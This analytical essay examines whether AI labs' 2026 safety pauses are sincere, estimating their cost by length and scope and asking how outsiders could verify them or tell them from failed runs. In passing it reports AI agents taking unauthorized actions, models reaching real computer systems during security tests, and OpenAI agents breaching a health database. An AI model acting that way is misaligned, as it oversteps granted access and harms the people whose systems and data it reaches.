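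People within a company also disagree. Its safety staff might value the lower risk at $10 billion and its finance chief at nothing. Outsiders would then mainly learn from a pause who won the argument. Patell and Guest point out that most signalling theory assumes the sender's aims stay the same, but companies replace their leaders, and leaders change their minds. A lab that pauses sincerely this year may have different managers by the time a law takes effect.

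Companies sometimes do things that look like signals but weren't meant that way. Rosenstock argues that if we treat everything a company does as strategy, questioning what an action means amounts to accusing the company of bad faith. When Anthropic disclosed its November delay in its share prospectus, for example, it may have been thinking more about its legal duties than its public image.

Lastly, the audience may not reason in this way. Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened to go to war over a piece of territory. He varied what the threat cost the country and asked how likely the country was to carry it out. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If people judge a pause in the same way, a short one will do little for a lab's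 credibility, even if the lab is sincere. But legislators judging a company's restraint might respond differently from members of the public judging a threat of war.

In an earlier experiment by Quek, however, participants who were more determined to fight were more likely to pay a sunk cost to show it, as the theory predicts, but paying made no difference to how often their opponents backed down. If legislators and customers ignored pauses in the same way, a cynical lab would gain nothing by faking one. Any lab that paused would then probably be sincere, but few people would conclude that it was.

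## Estimating what a pause costs, by length and scope

Whether a pause is worth faking depends on what it costs the lab, and the figures of $1 billion for six weeks and $8 billion for six months were only illustrations. A better estimate starts with four things a lab can lose by pausing: sales of a model it has not released, ground to rivals, a newer model's help in building the next one, and the work its staff and chips would otherwise have done. Few pauses cause all four losses. Two informed estimates of what Anthropic's November delay cost differ enormously.

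### Sales of the delayed model

A hold on general release costs sales from the first day, because the model is finished and customers would buy it. A delay to pretraining costs nothing at first. Anthropic's next model would still have needed RL and testing after pretraining, so the company will lose those sales in 2027, if at all. A pause in RL starts to cost sales somewhere between those two points. Limits on staff use of a model cost no sales directly.

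Anthropic's share prospectus reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the three months to 30 September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is $1.29 billion a week, or $7.7 billion over six weeks. If the delayed model would have added 10% to revenue, a six-week delay loses about $0.77 billion of sales. A rougher revenue figure of $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's pace in the summer of 2026, gives almost the same loss, about $0.75 billion.

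This treats revenue as flat, but Anthropic's rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026). If revenue grew by 47% in the last quarter of the year, as it did in the third, weekly revenue would be about $1.9 billion and the six-week loss about $1.1 billion.

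The 10% is the weakest number in the estimate. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, and customers whose spending grows that fast might well pay a lot more for a better model. But The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers could cut their spending or switch to cheaper or open-source models. Customers who are content with a cheaper model lose little by waiting for a stronger one. A new model also takes some of its sales from the lab's older models. The six-week loss would be $0.39 billion if the new model added 5%, and $2.3 billion if it added 30%.

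The damage is also smaller than the lost sales, because running a model for customers costs money. If Anthropic keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar, $0.77 billion of lost sales means about $0.39 billion of lost profit. The company had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026), so it could easily cover that loss. In the earlier illustration, a cynical lab stood to gain $2 billion by pausing. A hold on general release would have to last about 31 weeks before the lost profit on a model that adds 10% to sales matched that gain.

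Losing an existing customer is worse than missing an extra sale, because the lab loses everything the customer was spending. Anthropic had around 250 customers who had each spent at least $10 million over the previous year, so losing 25 of them for a year would cost at least $250 million in sales. Some of this damage may begin before a lab pauses anything. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* (The Information) that some start-up customers became alarmed after Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in September of slowing down.

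### The lead over rivals

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He reasoned that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. A lab with a three-month lead that lost all six weeks would lose nearly half of its lead. That estimate holds only if its rivals keep going at full speed and the lab makes up none of the lost time.

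Google kept going, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Coding is one of Anthropic's main businesses, so some customers may well have moved, but the pretraining delay cannot have been the reason. Google must have trained those models by early November, and Anthropic's next model would not have been ready to compete with them even if its training had started on time. The hold on general release is a likelier reason, if Anthropic was holding back a finished model. The pretraining delay will matter later, when customers are waiting for Anthropic's competitor to Gemini 4 and it arrives six weeks late.

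OpenAI gained less. On 18 November, the day Google released Neon, OpenAI said it had temporarily halted some training and postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, according to an Axios report relayed by Inc. Russia. Axios' sources warned that a lab that delays releases can lose customers and its technical lead. When two of Google's rivals are delayed at once, they lose less ground to each other, but both lose ground to Google.

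Claude Mythos is the only case in which a lab has said afterwards how much of its lead it lost by pausing. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches, but he did not say how many months. The hold may also have cost Anthropic sales. Its revenue from March to June was about $13 billion, so a model that added 10% would have brought in about $1.3 billion over those four months.

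A hold on general release does not stop a lab from training its next model, so it is unclear why Anthropic's lead would have shrunk. Amodei probably meant its lead in models customers could buy, since rivals had four months to release something comparable. Its lead in models it had built may not have changed much. Its staff were apparently using Mythos for part of that time, because a mid-year forecast discussed below treats the model as one reason their coding sped up.

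The hold may even have protected some of the lead, because rivals could not easily copy a model they were not allowed to use. Labs can train their models on a rival model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and says this group probably includes other AI labs copying Claude in this way.

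Amodei's November essay claims more broadly that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is plausible for Mythos, but he has an interest in making the losses sound large, because a larger sacrifice is more impressive and because Anthropic uses such losses to argue that labs should slow down together. According to a summary published by Fudan University, the company argued in June that a lab pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

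### Help from newer models

If a lab stops its staff from using a newer model, it loses the model's help immediately. If it delays the training run instead, the loss comes later, when the model would have been ready. Holding back general release doesn't cause this loss, because staff can keep using the model. Pausing outside tests of the model's hacking skill doesn't either, unless staff must wait for the results before using it.

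The size of the loss depends on how much the models help, and published measures of that vary widely. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, Financial Express reports, and the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But code is easy to produce in quantity, and more of it does not mean proportionally faster progress. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, which suspects that employees overestimate the effect. METR estimated that Anthropic's development as a whole was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI tools only part of the reason, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until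 2027?* (2026).

The AI Futures forecast allows a rough estimate of how much coding speed a lab loses when a delay keeps its staff on an older model. If staff with the newest model work four times as fast as they would without AI, their extra speed is 4 − 1 = 3. The forecast has this extra speed doubling about every five months. With a model six weeks older, staff would have about 83% of the extra speed and work about 3.5 times as fast as they would without AI. With a model two weeks older, they would work about 3.8 times as fast. The lab would therefore lose about 13% of its coding speed in the first case and 5% in the second, for as long as the restriction lasted. Overall progress would slow by less, since research involves much more than writing code.

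Anthropic's 14-day rule causes only this kind of loss. It does not bar the company from selling a new model during the two weeks, and staff may use the model for safety, alignment and security work from the start, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's 11-day September pause went further because it stopped inference with tools for the company's most capable models. Staff who relied on those models as coding agents would have had to use weaker ones or write more of the code themselves.

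### Staff and computing power

When a lab stops one kind of work, its employees and chips can usually do something else. Mathur reports that Anthropic first moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and inference. A second group of 100 or more includes some of Anthropic's senior technical leaders. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that the announcement was more than a delay because moving researchers away from making models more capable is also costly.

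Wages are a small part of this cost. Suppose 160 people move, about 3% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and each costs $1 million a year. Their pay for six weeks is less than $20 million, and Anthropic would have paid it anyway. The company mainly loses the work they would otherwise have done. That loss may be small for pretraining staff, since their next big run has been postponed. It is larger for RL staff, who still have models to improve, and for inference staff, who make models cheaper to run. If they stay in their new jobs after January, the loss will outlast the delay.

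Anthropic also benefits from these transfers. Mathur reports that the company is improving its RL environments and pretraining data to make the next model better aligned, and customers also want a model that does what they ask. Replacing outside software with its own should make Anthropic harder to hack. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. If the delay strengthens that reputation, Anthropic may attract engineers it would otherwise have struggled to hire.

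Chips cost much more than staff. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September under contracts that are nearly all for computing. That is $1.36 billion a week, slightly more than the company was earning. If all that computing power stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $8 billion.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped anything like that much in 2026. Many of Anthropic's chips run Claude for paying customers, and the company can switch the chips reserved for the delayed run to RL, smaller experiments or serving more customers. If the run would have taken a fifth of Anthropic's computing power and the company found other work for three-quarters of those chips, the ones left idle would cost about $0.4 billion over six weeks. Some of the contracts contain termination rights or tie payment to the delivery of capacity, so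 a lab that planned a long pause could avoid part of the bill.

Adding that $0.4 billion to the $0.77 billion of lost sales would count the same loss twice. Anthropic owes the money for the chips whether it trains or not, and the lost sales already reflect not having the model that the idle chips would have produced.

### Six weeks or three days

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a very different estimate of the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in the project's forecasting model, delaying the pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

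The main assumption behind this result is that the lab's other research continues. While the large run is delayed, staff can still find better training methods and improve existing models with RL, then apply what they learn when the run starts. In Anthropic's case, Amodei has confirmed that smaller-scale research continued.

Waiting periods are much more important in the same forecasting model. Lifland measured them against two milestones. The first is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research and development. The second is a more advanced AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

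| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei wants Congress to require | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that the range of possible outcomes is wide. They assume that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day figure also assumes that the lab keeps the rule throughout the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company calls it an experiment, so its effect could easily be smaller.

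A waiting period has more effect than a single late training run because it recurs with each new model. It also matters more as progress speeds up. If the speedup AI gives to coding doubles every five months, a model two weeks out of date provides about 94% of the newest model's speedup. If it doubled every month, the older model would provide only about 73%. That would help explain why the same wait delays the later milestone about twice as long as the earlier one.

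Lifland and Amodei are partly measuring different things. Amodei is considering Anthropic's position over the next few months, when rivals will have new models on sale and Anthropic will not. Lifland is asking when AI will reach a level that may be years away, which gives a lab time to catch up. A run that starts six weeks late could easily produce a model that goes on sale six weeks late, while the model after it arrives almost on time. The company would then lose six weeks of the additional sales from the new model, but the technology would be delayed by only a few days.

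Lifland and Amodei seem to disagree about how much lost time a lab can recover. Lifland's estimate of a delay of two to three days out of 42 implies that Anthropic would eventually make up about 95% of the time, whereas Amodei said that continuing research would recover "some (but far from all)" of it. Amodei knows far more about his company's research plans, but he may be describing the gap when the next model comes out, which would be wider than the gap a year later. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so he was unlikely to be impressed by six weeks. His figures still deserve to be taken seriously because the reasoning behind them is simple. Delaying one stage of work has little lasting effect if the rest continues.

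When other labs join a pause, each lab can lose less while the technology is delayed more. If one lab waits 60 days before using each new model in its research, it risks its lead, and the technology may arrive hardly any later because a rival develops it first. If every lab waits, none loses its place, and the technology arrives later everywhere. Evidence that a lab lost money by pausing therefore bears on its sincerity, but is weak evidence of how much the pause delayed the technology.

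### How the cost grows

Broader pauses cost more because they affect the lab in more ways at once.

| What stops | Lost sales | Lost help from newer models | What staff and chips can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | From the first day | None | Nearly all their usual work |
| Start of pretraining | Months later, if at all | When the late model would have been ready | Smaller experiments, RL, serving customers |
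| RL on the newest models | Once the next release slips | When the improved models would have been ready | Pretraining, smaller runs, serving customers |
| Staff use of the newest model | None directly | From the first day | Usual work with older models |
| All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Once the next release slips | From the first day | Security work, weaker models, serving customers |

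Every row can also cost the lab some of its lead, and the last row is the fastest way to lose it.

Stopping a second stage can delay a lab more if the first is already paused, because the lab can no longer use the second to make up for lost progress. Anthropic could use the chips from its delayed run for smaller research. If it had stopped that research too, many of those chips would have had no good use, except perhaps serving more customers, and the delay to its capabilities would have been much closer to six weeks than three days.

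The effect of length is less regular. Lost sales rise steadily as long as customers are willing to wait. Assuming Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a new model that would raise it by 10%, and half of each dollar of sales kept as profit, a hold on general release costs about $0.13 billion after two weeks, $0.39 billion after six weeks and $1.7 billion after six months. If revenue keeps growing, later weeks cost more than earlier ones.

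But customers may not wait six months. If the pause also drove away 5% of the company's existing business for a year, the company would lose another $1.7 billion of profit, bringing the total to about $3.4 billion. For the total to reach the $8 billion in the earlier illustration, the company would have to lose about another 14% of a year's revenue, perhaps because a rival had overtaken it. A loss that large could come suddenly once the pause outlasted the lab's lead.

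In a long pause, staff also run out of other useful work. During the first few weeks, pretraining staff can fix security problems and run small experiments they had postponed. After several months, they are likely to be left mostly with questions that only a full-size run can answer, while the lab still pays for its chips. A lab could probably repeat OpenAI's 11-day stop several times a year without much commercial harm, as long as the stops did not fall just before a release. Six unbroken months of the same restrictions would do more harm, because the lab could neither finish a new frontier model nor use its best existing ones to prepare the next.

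## Checking the cost from outside the company

To estimate what a delayed training run cost, outsiders need to know the day the lab meant to start and the day it actually started. Tech Trenches objected that only Anthropic knows both dates for its November run, and that "there is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a summer 2026 essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares, had already asked whether anyone would notice if the company slowed or stopped work on its next model.

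Outsiders can still collect some evidence without the lab's help, mostly about what it sells and how much computing power it buys. Very little of this evidence covers how the lab uses that power.

### Releases, prices and usage

A model's release date is the most reliable public evidence, because every customer can see it. But the lab finished most of the training weeks or months earlier, so the models Anthropic released on 9 November are no evidence about a run due to start that month. Anthropic's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). A lab that prepares several models at once can postpone one and still release something new every few weeks.

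A lab may also never sell its best model. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's staff were "heavily" using the unreleased Model 2 for coding, agent work and generating data. Anyone who judged the company's progress by its products would have missed this.

Prices are harder to interpret. If a postponed run frees some chips, the lab can use them to serve customers, who may then see lower prices or looser usage limits. New chips or a competitor's price cut would have the same effect.

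Usage shares come from surveys of businesses and from services that pass customers' requests on to many labs' models and publish how much traffic each lab receives. These services miss large companies that buy directly from a lab. Usage also depends heavily on what rivals release, so if Claude's share fell this winter, Google's Gemini 4 might be the cause. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, before the November delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi blamed several Opus models that customers disliked and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

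### Computing bills, buildings and electricity

Company accounts give reliable totals. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish quarterly results and have its yearly accounts audited. But Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for computing "regardless of actual usage", according to Wall Street Journal figures that Zvi quotes. Those bills are the same whether the chips train a model, answer customers' questions or do nothing.

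Anthropic's spending will probably rise during the delay. It expected SpaceX, another supplier, to deliver the last of the capacity it had ordered in December, after which Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Its accounts for the last quarter of 2026 may therefore show it spending faster than ever while its largest training run is delayed.

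Suppliers' accounts are a useful check on the lab's own. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* pointed out that an earlier version of the SpaceX deal, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, had become public through SpaceX's filing. Augment is a marketplace for shares in private companies, so it had an interest in drawing attention to Anthropic, but the filing is a public document. Two companies that report the same contract should give matching figures, and neither has to reveal what the chips were used for.

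Satellite pictures show data centres under construction and the cooling equipment around them, and building permits and applications for grid connections often include how much power a site will need. Outsiders can use these sources to estimate roughly how many chips a site could run, and to find data centres that their owners have not announced. The same sources are much less useful for tracking one lab's training, because labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies that also serve other customers.

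Electricity use might seem a better guide, since a halted run should leave chips idle. But idle chips waste money, so the lab gives most of them other work. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 megawatts and the halted run was taking a fifth of its chips. As in the earlier estimate of Anthropic's costs, assume that three-quarters of those chips find other work, which leaves 5% of the lab's chips idle. If an idle chip and its share of the cooling still draw 30% of their normal power, electricity use falls by

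1,000 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 35 megawatts

That is a 3.5% fall, which hot weather or a busy week for customers could easily hide. If none of the chips were put to other work, the fall would be 14%, and someone with the site's meter readings would probably notice. If all of them were, the readings would barely change.

A postponed run is even harder to detect. Its chips keep running their existing workloads, so electricity use does not change on the day the run was supposed to begin.

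Outsiders might learn more from the pattern of a data centre's electricity use than from the total. Thousands of chips in a large training run work in step, so their power use can rise and fall together within seconds, whereas serving customers uses power more steadily. But electricity companies don't normally publish such detailed readings, and data centres use batteries and other methods to smooth out the swings. A large RL run could also look much like pretraining.

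### What staff do and what they tell people

Job advertisements and profiles on professional networking sites show which teams are growing, but they are a poor guide to a short pause because few people update their profiles for a temporary reassignment. Over the summer, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The engineers were to return to their old jobs once their teams had met certain security goals.

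The same change may be easier to see in Anthropic's product announcements, because its product teams stopped developing new features. Outsiders could count the updates announced before, during and after the summer. A drop would support Anthropic's account, although nearly finished features would have kept appearing for a while.

The best evidence about a training run would come from the people who work on it. Journalists' unnamed sources have been right about Anthropic before. On 19 September, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company might release a model soon and delay its share listing until after the November elections. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three days later, and the listing followed on 19 November.

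Rumours can also exaggerate a real event. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, in the days before Amodei's November essay, industry insiders were claiming Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some experts thought the claims were overblown. Anthropic did announce new results on encryption, but US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat from them.

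Former staff can speak more freely. Jacob Coxon spent three years doing pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic before he resigned on 8 September, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Someone in his job would know when a run was due to start, but he left too early to see the November delay. He has since spoken at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. If a critic like him confirmed a delay, that would carry more weight than the same statement from an admirer of the company.

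So far nobody has publicly called the November delay a fake. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, Jacob Young argued that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone would blow the whistle. If he is right, continued silence is evidence that the delay is real, and the more likely a leak would be, the stronger that evidence is. For example, if we start with a 20% chance that the delay is fake, and a 50% chance that an employee would expose a fake by the spring, then silence until spring would lower the chance that it is fake to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80), or about 11%.

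Half may be too generous, because employees own shares that would lose value in a scandal and labs can keep a pause quiet. Anthropic's summer pause and OpenAI's October restart both seem to have stayed out of the press until the companies disclosed them. Another commenter, Archimedes, suggested a way to fake a pause that would leave a whistleblower little to expose. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Managers could then describe an ordinary gap between runs as a delay without inventing a schedule, and employees might honestly disagree about whether the November date had ever been firm.

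### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic listed the delay among the risks in its prospectus of 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote that it had "recently" put off a pretraining run for "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* places the passage in the same section and gives the same reason. EconoTimes was still reporting the disclosure on 19 November, when trading began, so Anthropic had apparently not removed it from later versions.

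The prospectus also covers the summer pause. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had reached real computer systems during the security tests before the pause, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI has not listed its shares, so it has made no comparable statement about its own training pauses.

The law makes a false statement in a prospectus unusually risky for a company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, included an important false statement when it took effect. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they relied on the statement. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who must show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. Deliberately lying in the document is a crime that carries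 up to five years in prison.

A company blog post seldom carries such risks. Amodei's essay of 30 November is different because he by then headed a listed company, and American law forbids him to mislead investors anywhere, including online. But investors who sued over the essay would have to prove that he knew it was false or was reckless about the truth, and that they lost money because of it. Anthropic would be liable for an honest mistake in the prospectus but not for one in the essay.

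The two documents also had different readers. Anthropic wanted investors to expect growth, and Zvi thought the company was using the prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It therefore had little reason to invent a delay there, whereas a large sacrifice would have impressed the essay's readers. The prospectus was also a poor place to advertise the delay. Its risk section runs to about 94 pages, and the delay was not among the ten main points Zvi drew from his close reading, one of which was that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

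Lawyers had their own reason to include the disclosure. American courts have sometimes faulted companies for describing something as a mere possibility when it had already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors continue a lawsuit against Facebook partly on those grounds. Anthropic would have risked a similar lawsuit if it had warned that safety measures could slow it down without mentioning that they already had. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). So although the disclosure is good evidence that a delay happened, it doesn't show much about how important Anthropic thought the delay was.

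The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker than it looks, because securities law mainly protects investors from hidden bad news, not invented bad news like a fake delay. If the truth came out, investors would learn that managers had lied, but also that the company's next model was further along than they had thought. Investors suing over the prospectus could recover no more than the shares' fall below the $83 offer price, and the shares closed at $106.45 on 30 November. Prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, could still act even if nobody had lost money. The law more strongly deters using a safety delay to hide a failed run, because investors would have lost money by not knowing about the failure.

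No official has checked the training calendar, either. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

The filing also leaves several facts about the delay open:

- Anthropic gave no dates. Neither "recently" nor "more than a month" tells us when the run was due to begin.
- The delay in the prospectus is probably the one Amodei described in November, as Tech Trenches assumes, because both involve pretraining, theft of weights and a similar length of time. If they were separate delays, Anthropic gave up more than its critics think.
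- The stated reason can be true without being the only one. SpaceX was due to finish delivering chips in December, so a run that starts in January may have more computing power available than one that started in November.
- Anthropic did not put a figure on what the delay might cost it. Wang and Soni also found no figure for safety research spending in the draft.

Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027, will be a chance to check some of this. The report must update the company's list of risks, and Amodei and the finance chief must personally certify it. If Anthropic mentions the delay again and adds when the run began, outsiders will have at least one of the two missing dates in a document that is risky to falsify.

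### Pauses ranked by how visible their cost is

A pause is easiest to verify when customers lose something they already had. Pauses earlier in a model's development are harder to verify, and those that affect only how staff use a model are the hardest. The table is ordered from easiest to hardest to verify.

| What the lab does | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraws a model from sale | Customers lose access that day, and earlier sales indicate the loss | How many customers switch to the lab's other models |
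| Withholds a finished model but lets partners use it, as with Claude Mythos | Partners can confirm that the model exists and works | When the hold began, and how well the model would have sold |
| Cancels a planned launch, as with GPT-6.1 Astra | The launch date passes without a release, if the date was public | Whether the model was good enough to sell |
| Holds back models it has not named | Almost nothing, since customers do not know what is missing | Which models are ready, and how good they are |
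| Halts training that is under way | Perhaps a later release than expected | The length of the halt, and what the chips did meanwhile |
| Postpones a run that has not started | Perhaps a later release than expected | Both start dates |
| Makes staff wait before using a new model in research | Nothing | When the wait began, and whether staff kept to it |

None of the 2026 safety pauses belongs in the first row. The closest case came in June, when Anthropic blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and customers lost both models at once, but it did so to comply with a government order.

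Outsiders can see that a product is missing without knowing how much withholding it cost the lab. A lab may hold back a very large model partly because it lacks the chips to run it cheaply for millions of customers, in which case it gives up fewer sales than it appears to. The November hold on general release is less visible than the Mythos hold because customers haven't heard of the postponed models, which Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* describes only as "some advanced models".

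The 14-day rule is in the last row because outsiders do not know when Anthropic finishes training a model, so they cannot count the days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei did not mention anyone checking the wait, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing that record. By Lifland's estimates, repeated waits like this would delay the most dangerous capabilities far more than one late training run, so a lab that chose its pauses mainly to impress outsiders would neglect one of the most useful kinds.

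A lab can make a less visible pause easier to check by announcing its plans early. If Anthropic had published the November start date in the summer, outsiders could now compare it with January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions to slow down. Publishing dates in advance would make pacing predictable, but verifying when a run began would still take someone inside the lab, such as an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with roughly an employee's access).

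## Telling a safety pause from a failed training run or other trouble

An evaluator could confirm that Anthropic moved its run from November to January and still not know whether the company chose to wait or had to. On 30 November someone on X, in a post that Freedom Bunker reproduced, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and rebranding the delay "as heroic moral restraint".

That is the plateau reading, and the alleged trouble could take several forms. The lab's methods may have stopped producing better models, or one run may have failed although the methods still work. The lab may be short of chips or money, or its lawyers may want it to stop after an incident. Each kind of trouble would leave different evidence.

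### The plateau talk of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, which staff called Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported days later that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Until then, labs had relied on more pretraining data and computing power to improve their models. Altman answered on X that "there is no wall".

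OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not excel on benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per word of input as it did for the older GPT-4o, and stopped offering them GPT-4.5 that summer. Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that AI progress was ending.

They were right that pretraining was giving smaller gains for the money. But labs had already found another way to improve their models. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other labs soon released similar models.

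OpenAI could have blamed safety for Orion's slow progress but did not. The press reported the disappointing results more than three months before the model went on sale, so a lab that presented a bad training run as a safety pause would risk a similar leak.

### Progress since then

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Benchmarks tend to test well-defined tasks, so the index may overstate how much more useful the models have become, but it shows no plateau.

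AI models kept improving through the autumn of the pauses. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives mid-November scores on Artificial Analysis's main index of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Astra, only eleven weeks old, had about 57. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on another index. Bohdan Didenko, a machine-learning engineer who wants society to rethink the pace of AI, told the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal that he saw no obvious technical limits.

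A general stall in AI progress therefore cannot explain the pauses of 2026. One lab could still have failed privately, and its rivals' progress would have made that failure more embarrassing and an excuse more tempting.

### Short of chips

A lab that lacks chips may have to wait regardless of its views on danger. OpenAI at first released GPT-4.5 only to its highest-paying subscribers because, Altman said, the company had run out of graphics chips. Anthropic's delay also looks suspicious because SpaceX's last delivery of chips is due in December.

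Suppose a training run takes 12 weeks on all the chips a lab has planned for it, but half of them will arrive six weeks late. If the lab cannot add chips once the run has begun, starting at once with half of them takes 24 weeks, while waiting for the rest takes 18, so a lab with no safety worries would also wait. If the lab can add the late chips partway through, starting at once is faster. It completes three weeks' worth of work in the first six weeks and the remaining nine weeks' worth at full speed, finishing after 15 weeks. A chip shortage therefore explains a delay only if the lab cannot easily enlarge a run that has begun, or has a better use for the chips it already has.

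OpenAI's pause in September is hard to explain this way. It stopped training that was already running, so the chips were there.

### Short of money

The best case that the labs' warnings are financially motivated is in a September 2026 commentary on the Israeli news site Ynet. Training costs had become enormous, investors wanted a return on the hundreds of billions of dollars they had put in, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. A company that discloses its finances has to explain why it spends so much and when it will make a profit. By talking about safety, it can present delays and heavy spending as caution rather than as signs of technical difficulty or a weak business model. The commentary still treats the dangers as real and describes the labs' leaders as balancing sincere concern with business needs.

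Anthropic, however, was not short of cash when it announced its delay. It had raised about $81 billion from its listing eleven days earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A company with large losses might still want a good story for investors, but pausing alone is an odd way to save money, because its rivals would keep improving and could take its customers. A slowdown by every lab would save the company much more, because it could spend less on keeping up. The need for money therefore explains the September calls for a joint slowdown better than it explains a pause by one company.

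### Fear of lawsuits

OpenAI was facing growing legal trouble when it stopped work in September. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and then asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* adds that OpenAI apologised for how it had handled its agents' breach of an Australian health database, and that the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of several AI companies on 30 September. OpenAI therefore had a strong legal reason to avoid another breach that month.

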